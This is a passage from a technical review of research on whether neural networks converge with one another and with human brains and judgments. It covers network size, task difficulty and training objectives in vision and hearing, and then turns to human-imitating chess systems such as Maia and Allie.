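Networks with 256 units differed less from one another than networks with 64 did, in dynamics, weights and behaviour. A finer comparison on the flip-flop task, with 12 sizes from 32 to 512 units, showed the same trend for dynamics and weights. The larger networks varied less even though they had at least as many solutions available, since a larger network can reproduce any solution of a smaller one by leaving its spare units unused. Cao and Yamins, by contrast, suggest that researchers who study a simple task should use a network only just large enough for it.

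The two positions are compatible, because Cao and Yamins's argument is about which solutions exist, while the experiment shows which ones training reaches. Training reaches some solutions more often than others. Averaging may be one reason for the trend. If a network's activity depends on an average over many units with random starting weights, chance differences between networks are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units, so going from 64 units to 256 would halve them.

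The effect of size also depends on how the networks learn. Larger networks tend to learn lazily, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning about the same at every size. Without this control, the widest flip-flop networks learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

The experiment tests Cao and Yamins's advice only indirectly, because nobody established how many units each task needs. The penalties on the weights come closer to a direct test, because they reduce what a network can do with a given number of units. One penalty pushed many weights towards zero, and the other limited the recurrent weights to a few main patterns. Both made the networks more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour.

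Network size also complicates the main result. Yamins and Nayebi state the contravariance principle for networks of a fixed size, and every network in the experiments on difficulty had 128 units. That is about 43 units per channel with 3 channels, but only 4 with 32. Because the harder task also left fewer units per channel, either difficulty or limited network size could explain why the dynamics converged. Adding units in proportion to the number of channels would help separate the two explanations.

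### Agreement among networks is not agreement with people

Huang and colleagues did not compare any of their networks with a person or an animal, and networks can become more alike while becoming less like people. For example, suppose a single number describes each solution, and the human solution is 0. Three networks trained on an easy task end up at −2, 0 and 2, and three trained on a hard task end up at 4, 5 and 6. The average distance between networks falls from 2.7 to 1.3, but the average distance from the human solution rises from 1.3 to 5.

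Networks can converge with one another without converging with people. In Geirhos and colleagues' study of altered pictures, the networks agreed well with one another on errors but, in two of three experiments, hardly at all with people. Convergence among networks would imply convergence with people if the networks could reach the human solution and if harder tasks drew all the reachable solutions together. But networks that differ only in the randomness of their training explore a small part of the possible solutions. They share an architecture, a training algorithm and a set of data, none of which exactly matches a brain's.

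People differ from one another, so networks that are too uniform can be unlike them. Huang and Rajan recommend smaller networks or lazy learning to researchers who want networks that vary as much as people or animals do. Huang and colleagues also suggest adding a second task to animals' training, which should make their behaviour less varied. If it did, difficulty would affect variation among brains as well as among networks, but brains and networks might still arrive at different solutions.

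### Hard tasks and networks of different designs

A brain and a network differ in much more than their starting weights, so a more informative test is whether difficulty makes networks of different designs more similar. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) varied the difficulty of a classification task for networks that used either tanh or ReLU. Tanh levels off for both large positive and large negative inputs, while ReLU is flat only below zero.

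Their simplest task has four clusters of points, two in each class. For example, the centres of the first class could be at (1, 1, δ) and (−1, −1, δ), and those of the second at (1, −1, −δ) and (−1, 1, −δ). A network can tell the classes apart from the third coordinate alone if δ is 1, but if δ is 0 that coordinate is useless and the task becomes XOR, in which the class depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign.

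Alleman and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between a network's internal responses matched the similarities between the correct labels. On the easy version, tanh and ReLU networks both classified the points well. The tanh networks represented mainly the label and discarded much of the difference between clusters of the same class, while the ReLU networks preserved more of that difference.

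On XOR, the two kinds of network became more alike on this measure, since neither represented the points by their labels. This convergence means little, because a single hidden layer cannot produce a label-based representation for XOR. But in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, which are less constrained, the last layer followed the labels more closely with tanh than with ReLU, and the difference was larger on the harder of two tasks.

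Adding noise to the training inputs had the opposite effect, making the representations of tanh networks more like those of ReLU networks. Whether different designs converge can therefore depend on how the task is made harder.

The difference between tanh and ReLU networks came mainly from how their units respond to strong inputs. A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it, and each update tends to strengthen its response to them, so different units specialise in different clusters. A tanh unit stops learning from an input once its response is near either limit, which prevents this specialisation. When Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. They found the same kind of difference between tanh and ReLU networks trained on photographs.

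These results show that sharing a nonlinear function can make networks more alike. They do not contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which compare networks that use the same function. Huang and colleagues' main experiments used tanh throughout, so their networks may have been more alike than the tasks required.

### Coarse and fine categories compared with people

Mehta and Bonner provide the missing comparison with people. In a small network design, they found that training on broad classes matched human brain responses and judgments better than training on 1,000 categories. In three larger and more modern designs, broad classes again matched as well as or better than 1,000 categories, though each condition had only one network.

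They also reduced the number of photographs to 10,000, about 1% of the original set. Networks trained on broad classes with this small set matched human judgments better than a network trained on 1,000 categories with the full set. Limiting the data therefore mattered less for this measure than the choice of labels, which is evidence against the view that such limits outweigh the objective. This evidence is limited because there was again only one network per condition, and the CLIP-derived labels relied on a model trained on far more data.

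The effect of difficulty also depended on the part of the brain. In early visual areas, training of any kind made little difference, and an untrained network best matched the monkey's first visual area. In higher areas of the human brain, the match improved as Mehta and Bonner increased the number of WordNet groups. It exceeded the 1,000-class network's match only at 57 groups, whereas the match to human judgments did so at 10.

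Mehta and Bonner's way of measuring similarity may favour broad classes. The human judgments cover 1,854 kinds of object, of which 205 are living things, so only about 1.2% of all pairs consist of two living things. A network can score well by separating gorillas from engines and asparagus, even if it arranges the animals differently from how people do. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network in each of ten groups of objects, including living things, but they compared each object with all the others, not only with those in its own group. The results therefore do not show that training on broad classes leads a network to represent the finer differences between animals as people do.

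Training on broad classes also changed how the representation was organised, so the 1,000-class network was not simply a more detailed version of the broad-class one. Mehta and Bonner reduced both networks' representations to their main directions of variation. Whenever they kept three or more directions, the broad-class network matched people better.

Changing the number of classes changes both the difficulty of the task and which errors the loss penalizes. With 1,000 labels, the loss penalizes confusing two similar breeds of dog as much as confusing a dog with a lorry, whereas with broad labels there is no penalty for confusing the two breeds. The 1,000-class task is therefore harder, but it also does less to make the network group all dogs together and apart from lorries, as people do. The drop in resemblance between 57 groups and 1,000 categories could come from the difficulty or from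 this change in the objective.

Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people can distinguish far more kinds of object than they could learn from a few broad classes. They suggest that broad distinctions might come first and finer ones later. A useful test would be to train networks on the same 1,000 categories with a smaller penalty for confusing similar ones. If these networks matched human judgments as well as those trained on 57 groups, the extra difficulty of learning 1,000 categories would not have been the problem.

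## Experiments that change the objective and keep data and architecture

The 1,000-category networks in Mehta and Bonner's study may have matched people less well than networks trained on coarser categories because their loss penalizes all confusions equally. Training one architecture on the same photographs and labels with several losses would test the effect of the loss directly. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks from earlier work that had been trained this way. The scores below come from their odd-one-out test, on which guessing gives about 33% and the best achievable score is about 67%.

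### The same photographs and labels with different losses

All the networks in this comparison had the same 50-layer design, ResNet-50, and learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Their accuracies were similar, from 76.9% to 78.2%. With the usual loss, −ln p for the correct label, a network agreed with people on 50.9% of triplets. A variant called cosine softmax, which uses only the direction of the activity, not its overall strength, raised agreement to 52.8%. Another variant, label smoothing, lowered it to 45.8%.

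Label smoothing changes the target for the correct label from a probability of 1 to, for example, 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all the labels. Suppose a network sees a terrier and gives a probability of 5% to another breed of terrier and almost nothing to "lorry". The smoothed target gives both wrong labels the same probability, so the loss discourages the network from distinguishing between them. People's similarity judgments depend on such distinctions, which may be why agreement fell by five points even though accuracy rose slightly.

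The best and worst of these scores differ by seven points, about a fifth of the distance from guessing to the maximum. The photographs, labels, architecture and accuracy can't explain this difference, so the comparison shows that the objective affects representations. It doesn't show that a more human objective makes representations more human, because no one would say that cosine softmax is closer to human life than label smoothing is.

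Part of the effect is also superficial, because Muttenthaler and colleagues halved one gap between objectives by reweighting each network's activity to fit human choices. Before the reweighting, a network trained with a penalty on large outputs scored 47.7%, five points below cosine softmax. Afterwards, the two scored 54.2% and 56.7%. Cosine softmax may also have an advantage on this test because the test compares patterns by their cosine.

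Changing only the architecture had much less effect. Among 16 designs trained with the usual loss, Inception-V1 recognized 73.6% of the ImageNet photographs and NASNet-L 80.8%, but they agreed with people on 50.4% and 51.7% of triplets. Size also made little difference, since versions of the VGG design with 11, 13 and 16 layers all scored between 52.0% and 52.2%. These designs are all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Several transformers trained on ImageNet scored only 37% to 42%, but their training also differed in other ways, so the architecture may not be responsible.

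### Better at recognizing objects, worse at matching people

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared seven ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels, which is called self-supervised learning. Jigsaw trains the network to work out how shuffled pieces of a picture were arranged, and RotNet trains it to identify the angle by which a picture has been rotated. The other five methods make two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it, and train the network to represent the copies alike.

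A network could do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same representation. *Contrastive* methods prevent this by also pushing the copies' representations away from those of other photographs. *Non-contrastive* methods prevent it without such negative examples, for example by requiring each unit's activity to vary across photographs.

| Method | Kind | Object recognition | Odd-one-out agreement | Agreement after reweighting |
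|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Contrastive | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins | Non-contrastive | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| VICReg | Non-contrastive | 73.2% | Below 47.3% | 50.5% |
| SwAV | Non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| RotNet | Rotation | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Jigsaw | Rearrangement | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |

The two contrastive methods matched people better than the three non-contrastive ones but were worse at recognizing objects. This counts against the idea that networks become more human-like simply by getting better at recognition. Across all the networks in the study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10. When Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets from the categories of another image collection instead of human choices, the correlation was 0.70, so the triplet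 format does not explain the low correlation with people.

Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the contrastive methods' advantage to negative examples. This is plausible because the odd-one-out test depends on distances between different photographs, which contrastive training adjusts directly. They also report that reweighting reduced the differences among these methods, but in the individual scores the contrastive methods still led by about five points. So this gap, unlike those between supervised losses, doesn't look like a difference in how features are weighted.

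The objective may not be what produced this ranking. The contrastive networks came from one software library and the non-contrastive ones from their developers' own releases, so other details of training may have differed between the groups. Also, nobody measured how difficult the training tasks were. Object recognition is a separate test, and a low score on it doesn't mean that a network's training task was easy. Telling a copy of one photograph from many other photographs may constrain a network more than matching copies does, and both may constrain it more than choosing among a few angles. Task difficulty could therefore explain the ranking as well as the objective could.

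### Predicting choices while people learn

People use their knowledge of objects for much more than judging similarity. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 86 representations predict people's choices as they learn. In one task, 91 people decided which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 gifts, and found out after each choice whether they were right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the pictured object was. In the other task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points that depended on the same features. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize.

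For each trial, Demircan and colleagues fitted a simple linear learner to a network's representations of the earlier pictures and their outcomes, and had it predict the outcome for the new picture. They then tested how well these predictions accounted for the participant's choices, using the score

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L is the total of −ln p over the choices people made. Random guessing between two options costs ln 2, or 0.69, per choice. A model with an average loss of 0.52 would score 0.25.

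All but one of the 86 representations predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP ranked highest, taking the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Most of these predicted choices better than the features that determined the correct answers did, which is possible because people make mistakes.

Muttenthaler and colleagues had found no relationship between a network's size and its agreement with people. Demircan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between size and their score, and one of 0.52 between the number of training images and the score. They suggest that size begins to matter in their tasks because these place higher cognitive demands on people. But they pooled networks that differed in several ways. Suppose three small networks trained on ImageNet all score 0.2 and three large CLIP networks all score 0.3. Size would then correlate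 strongly with the score, even though it makes no difference within either group. Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing sizes within families of networks.

The two studies also differ from others on *intrinsic dimensionality*, the number of independent ways in which a representation varies. Demircan and colleagues found that networks with lower dimensionality predicted choices better (a correlation of −0.32), mainly among networks trained on both pictures and text. Earlier research on visual cortex had found either the opposite or no relationship. The difference may come from the task or from how dimensionality was measured. For points on a circle, which vary only by their angle, the method of Demircan and colleagues would give a dimensionality of about 1, because it uses distances between near neighbours. The earlier studies' method would give 2, because it counts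 the straight directions in which points spread out.

### The same pictures, with and without captions

CLIP's lead could come from its objective, matching pictures with their captions, or from its training data of at least 400 million images. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks that another group had trained on the same 15 million pictures with three objectives: CLIP's, SimCLR's, and both together. At every network size, networks trained with CLIP's objective predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR's, and networks trained with both did best.

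This comparison also reversed several of the correlations. Across the 86 representations, those that predicted people best tended to separate kinds of object more clearly, resemble the features behind the task more closely and have lower dimensionality. In the controlled set, SimCLR did better than CLIP in all three respects but predicted people less well, so none of the three explains why CLIP's objective was more successful.

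The controlled networks that predicted people better were also better at the learning tasks, so the objective may have improved the predictions by improving task performance. CLIP and SimCLR trained on the same pictures, but CLIP's objective also used captions, which carry information that SimCLR never received. A caption such as "a steel kettle on a stove" directly mentions the feature that decided which dinosaur wanted a gift. Switching between these two objectives therefore necessarily changes what the network learns from.

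The advantage also seems limited to behaviour. *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* compared networks from the same family, with architecture and dataset held constant, and found strong evidence that training with language improves predictions of how people judge images, but no evidence that it improves predictions of brain responses. The claim that a near objective produces human-likeness doesn't by itself predict this difference. One explanation is that people rely partly on words when they sort or rate objects, while much of the brain's visual response doesn't depend on them.

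### Labels or no labels: the evidence from brains

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared the two kinds of network with each other and with over 130,000 human trials, and found that the two kinds had a lot in common. People learn to see mostly without labels, so self-supervised training might seem closer to human learning than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The paper mentions several early results in which self-supervised networks had predicted brain activity or human perception better than supervised ones.

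Later comparisons disagree on whether supervised or unsupervised training gives the better match to brain responses. *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity* (2024) tested networks trained on video and found that supervised ones predicted responses better in all nine brain regions. One of its comparisons was between a self-supervised network and the same network after further training on labels, so the architecture was the same but the amount of training differed. The reason for the advantage remained unclear. For speech, *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* found that unsupervised networks did at least as well as supervised ones. For mice, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that shallow networks with contrastive objectives gave the best match. That might be because mice have no use for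 1,000 categories, but as the title suggests, it might also reflect the limited resources of a small brain. None of these comparisons matched the training tasks for difficulty.

The results may be mixed partly because brain scores are insensitive to the objective. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data can predict the brain about equally well even when their intermediate layers are organized very differently. CLIP's layers followed the order of the visual areas, from early to late, while those of networks trained to classify or segment pictures did not. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found a similar problem using metamers, which are artificial pictures or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one. People can recognize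 some networks' metamers far better than others', but standard brain scores were fairly similar across the networks and did not capture most of this variation.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a more positive interpretation, based on hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions of variation in a network's activity) from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain activity were those that most networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain.

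If Chen and Bonner are right, changing the objective seldom changes a brain score by much because the score depends mainly on what all the objectives produce. This supports the convergence theories for the coarse structure of visual representations. However, a score that ten dimensions can account for measures little of what else a network and a brain represent, and the objective could have its largest effects there.

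### Hearing words, voices and other sounds

*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023), a study of hearing, has one of the clearest designs. The researchers trained two architectures, with 9 and 50 layers, on each of several tasks. Three of the tasks could use the same recordings because each clip contained a spoken word over a background sound and had labels for the word, the speaker and the background. A network had to identify the word (from 794), the speaker (from 433), the kind of background sound (from 517) or all three. A fourth task, recognizing 41 genres of music, used different recordings.

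The researchers then used each network to predict two sets of brain scans, one of 8 people and one of 20, taken while they listened to 165 two-second natural sounds. The training task affected how well a network predicted the brain's responses to speech, music and pitch in particular. Networks trained on the three tasks at once gave the best predictions overall, and networks trained on any one of those tasks gave better predictions than networks trained on musical genre. The main results held for both sets of scans, and with both linear prediction and representational similarity analysis.

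Because the recordings and architectures were the same, the differences among the first three tasks are good evidence that the objective has an effect. The poorer result for musical genre is weaker evidence, since both the recordings and the number of categories changed. The success of the combined task supports the difficulty theory at least as well as the objective theory. A network that can do all three tasks can do each of them, so the combined task is harder in Cao and Yamins's sense. It is also closer to everyday hearing, in which people follow the words, recognize the voice and notice a passing car.

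Background noise raises the same problem. Networks trained to recognize speech in noise predicted brain responses better than networks trained on speech in quiet, and Tuckute and colleagues suggest that hearing in noise may have constrained the auditory system in a similar way. Noise makes the task harder without changing the objective, but it also makes the recordings more like what people normally hear. Training with an unnatural distortion that people find equally difficult would help separate the effects of difficulty and naturalness. If it improved the match to brain responses as much as ordinary noise did, difficulty would be the better explanation.

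Tuckute and colleagues had already relied on the difficulty theory when they chose which existing networks to test. They left out networks trained on tasks with few categories, such as recognizing spoken digits, because these tasks probably don't constrain a representation much. The study therefore cannot show how poorly a network trained on an easy hearing task would do.

### Keeping the objective and changing the data

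The effect of an objective is easier to judge alongside the effect of the training data. Raugel and colleagues kept the objective and architecture the same and trained three networks, each on 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The objective needed no labels, so all three networks could share it. They found that training improved the match with the human brain in every case, but everyday photographs gave a better match than the other two kinds in most regions, from the first visual area to the prefrontal cortex.

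This is evidence that the data matter even when the objective doesn't change. But all the networks were tested on predicting responses to everyday photographs, and two were trained without any, so part of their disadvantage may come from the unfamiliar pictures. Satellite images could also be easier or harder to learn from than photographs, and nobody measured whether they were.

Other comparisons suggest the same. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, networks with the same architecture learned to categorize either varied pictures or faces alone. Those trained on varied pictures better predicted responses in brain regions that specialize in faces, bodies and places. *Only Brains Align with Brains* summarizes a large comparison by Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) in which very different architectures matched the brain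 about equally well, and the variety of a network's training images, or "visual diet", most consistently influenced the match. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* instead describes earlier research as showing that data and objective both often matter more than architecture.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested pairs of transformers with the same design and the same kind of loss, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a larger version with about 21,000 categories. In three such pairs, the larger collection raised odd-one-out agreement by 5.9 to 7.3 points, roughly the same as the seven-point gap between the best and worst losses for ResNet-50. After reweighting, the larger collection's advantage was still 6.0 and 8.3 points in two of those pairs, while most of the differences between supervised losses had shrunk to two or three points. But a bigger network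 of the same type gained nothing after reweighting (51.4% with the small collection and 51.3% with the large one), so the larger collection doesn't always help.

A large amount of data can compensate for a plain objective. A very large transformer trained only to classify about three billion images into about 30,000 categories reached 61.2% after reweighting, while the networks trained on pictures and text scored between 59.9% and 61.2%. Captions therefore aren't necessary for the best scores on this measure. The benefit of more data also has limits, since the picture-and-text networks scored about the same with datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images.

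More data usually comes with other changes. The larger ImageNet also has more varied photographs and finer categories, which make the task harder. This complicates Mehta and Bonner's finding that fine categories reduce the match with human judgments. Enough added variety may prevent most of that reduction, or may outweigh it.

### What makes an objective close to human goals

These experiments show that the training objective affects how closely a system resembles human cognition, but not that objectives closer to human goals produce a closer resemblance. To test that, researchers would have to rank objectives by their closeness to human goals before looking at the results, which hardly any study does. Without such a ranking, they could easily justify either result afterwards by saying that contrastive learning is natural because people recognize things from different angles, or that supervised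 learning, had it done better, is natural because parents name things for their children.

Such judgments about what is natural for people can also be wrong. EcoSet, a collection of photographs, was built partly to make networks see more as people do, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on it matched human similarity judgments less well than networks trained on ImageNet. After reweighting, for example, AlexNet, an early network design, scored 51.3% with EcoSet and 53.8% with ImageNet. This failed prediction concerned the training data rather than the objective.

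Kulveit's view that brains predict their sensory input suggests prediction as a different candidate for the brain's objective. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues in which networks trained to predict how the world changes gave good linear predictions of activity across the cortex. This result fits Kulveit's view, but a high score for one objective is not evidence that it is the closest to the brain's, particularly if most objectives lead to the same few shared dimensions.

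*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* comes closer to a proper test because the researchers made their prediction first. People tend to treat an object that looks like an animal, such as a mug in the shape of a cow, as similar to real animals, but standard networks do not. Further training gave one network this animal bias and another the opposite bias, towards treating such things as objects. The researchers expected the animal-biased network to better match the front part of a high-level visual region, where earlier research had found a strong animal bias. The correlations with activity there were 0.18 for the animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased one and 0.08 for the standard network. Further back in the same region, the two biased networks did not differ significantly.

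The two kinds of further training seem similar in difficulty, since both require a network to put lookalikes consistently on one side of the same boundary. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. However, the correlations are small, and the training effectively gave the first network the human answer. The first network's objective was close to a human one because it involved copying a human response, not because it involved solving a problem that people evolved to solve.

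## Systems trained to imitate people and systems trained to succeed

A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagined an advanced language model trained to predict the next chess move from every recorded game between people, but no computer games. The commenter expected it to learn human chess, because it would use its capacity to model what a grandmaster like Magnus Carlsen would do in each position. The commenter also expected it to lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win.

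Another reader replied that some records name the winner before they list the moves. A user could start a new record with the words "white wins", and a good enough predictor would then, in this reader's view, play at a superhuman level. By Bayes' rule, the heading changes the prediction as follows:

P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) × P(White wins | move)

Suppose that 90% of players choose a sound move that wins half the time, and 10% find a brilliant one that wins 80% of the time. The heading raises the probability of the brilliant move only from 10% to 15%. If people never play a move, its probability stays at zero, however good it is. The heading would therefore improve the predictor's play, but not to the level of an engine like Stockfish.

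Researchers have run much of this experiment, some of it before the commenter proposed it. Chess suits it because the rules are the same whether a system learns to match people's moves or to win. Chess ratings also measure strength precisely. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

### Maia, a network trained on human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks. Each learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The games came from Lichess, a website where the average rating was 1525. Maia's design is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman by playing against itself. But Maia learned to predict a person's next move, and it did so without tree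 search, which strong programs rely on to explore possible continuations.

The researchers tested Maia on 10,000 other games from each band. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Players have about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. The network trained on 1900-rated players predicted only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100.

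These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would choose the same move. Suppose that in one position, 50% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 20% move a knight. A network that always predicts castling is right 50% of the time, while two players picked at random agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A network can therefore match people's moves more often than another person would by always predicting the most common move. A perfect copy of human play would vary its moves as people do, so it would score lower.

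### Weakening an engine does not make it more human

Chess websites offer weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether such versions play more like people. They also tested copies of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, saved at earlier points in its training. Leela's version numbers below are on an internal scale and don't correspond to Lichess ratings.

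| Program | Version | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Searches 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Searches 5 deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Searches 15 deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela | 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela | 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela | 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia | 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia | 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
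| Maia | 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish, including those that play badly, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best Stockfish predictor of weak players' moves. Weakening Leela mostly made it match people's moves less often. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later reported that weakening Leela made almost no difference. Versions rated 1500, 2200 and 3200 matched 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0% of moves on average.

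These results count against the theory that human-likeness peaks at human performance, at least for the choice of moves. They are weaker evidence against the theory that human-likeness comes from limits on computation, because the limits on Stockfish were much looser than a person's. With 30 options at each turn, there are about 24 million sequences of five moves. Stockfish discards most of them early, but it still examines far more than a person could.

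The table also shows that a system trained to win plays many of the same moves as people. Leela was trained without human games, yet its strongest version matched 46% of the moves of 1900-rated players, compared with 52.9% for Maia. People also try to win, and many positions have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece. Both systems predicted people's moves better when one move was clearly the best, but Maia's lead was about the same whether the move was obvious or not.

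This gives the convergence theories some support, but strong programs did not converge closely with one another. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Leela agreed with the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players more often, in 63% of positions. Some of the disagreement between Leela and Stockfish must come from positions with several good moves. Leela and Maia also share a network design, while Stockfish works quite differently, so architecture may matter as well as the objective.

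The gap between Maia and Leela also does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two learned from different games. The number of games does not explain the gap, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. A cleaner test would be to train two networks on the same human games, one to predict every move and the other to choose moves that lead to wins.

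### Better predictions of human moves

Later systems predict people's moves more accurately. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine Maia networks with a single one, Maia-2, which learned from 169 million games and takes both players' ratings as inputs. Averaged over three skill groups, it predicted 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks they tested. It also gave a more plausible picture of how people improve. In 27% of positions, the probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with only about 1% for the original Maia, whose nine networks had learned separately.

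Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a text in which each move is a word. Their system, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games and predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia and 53.7% for GPT-3.5 on the same test. OpenAI did not design GPT-3.5 for chess, so training it to predict the next word in a large collection of text was enough for it to predict human moves better than Maia, a specialised network. However, GPT-3.5 is also far larger than Maia and may have been trained on more chess.

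*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which has the best published result in these comparisons, 57.1% on the same test. Maia-3 does better when given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, but people follow plans, so their earlier moves help predict their next one.

Monroe and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. Putting this network into Leela made the program more than 100 rating points stronger. They conclude that human-likeness and performance need not conflict. That is true of the architecture, which helped with both objectives. But the two networks were trained on different data and learned to do different things, so the result doesn't show that one network's play can become more human and more superhuman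 at once.

A network trained on a whole rating band mostly learns what the players in that band have in common. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adjusting Maia to an individual raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000 games, the adjusted network was often worse than the original. A newer method that starts from similar players needs only about 20 games.

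The networks also reproduce human weaknesses. Maia predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for biases already documented in human players, such as a tendency to follow rules of thumb taught in chess clubs. Most of them appeared in Maia's moves, even though Maia was playing in a team with Leela and so may have met positions unlike those in its training. However, Maia showed no more of the human reluctance to move pieces backwards than Leela did.

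### How a predictor can outplay the people it copies

The commenter's thought experiment assumed that a predictor of human games would play at a human level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether such a predictor could play better than all the players it had learned from. They trained networks to predict game records one character at a time, without giving them a board or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

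The result depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a network turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature τ, the network raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 1, it plays each move with the probability it predicts for people. If three moves have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the first move's probability to 0.9, and that probability approaches 1 as τ approaches 0.

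At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players face three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Each player is right two thirds of the time, and so is a network that copies their average behaviour. The researchers prove that such an average can never beat the best player. But in every position two of the three players are right, so a network that always plays the most common move is right every time. In the real games, the lower temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

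The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If most players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move. This matches Kulveit's distinction between random and systematic errors, since a low temperature removes only the random ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because stronger players choose more similar moves, and they found less variety in the games it had learned from. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that no human expert could find.

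The training objective was the same at every temperature, so a system's strength depends on how it uses its predictions as well as on what it has learned to predict. A low temperature also makes the system less like any individual player, because it removes the variety in people's choices.

### Why imitators fall short of strong players

Networks that imitate stronger players have the reverse problem, playing worse than those players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. Allie also played too weakly without search, performing at a rating of only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500.

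A network can match most of a human player's moves and still be much weaker, because a single blunder can lose a game. Suppose the player blunders once in 100 moves and the network once in 25. The difference affects only 3% of moves, but over a 40-move game the player has a 33% chance of blundering at least once, while the network has an 80% chance.

Jacob and colleagues suspected that the networks lacked strong players' ability to plan ahead. They added a search that tries out 50 continuations and balances two aims:

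expected result − λ × (distance from the human prediction)

The larger λ is, the more the search favors the moves Maia predicts people will make over those that seem most likely to win. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 points less accurate, but Jacob and colleagues found that it improved them if λ was large enough, by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. With some settings, the search predicted human moves more accurately than the original network and also beat it in more than 90% of games.

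The larger gains for stronger players fit the idea that these players look further ahead. But the gains do not show that people search the way the program does, because any method that removed blunders would make a network play more like people who seldom blunder.

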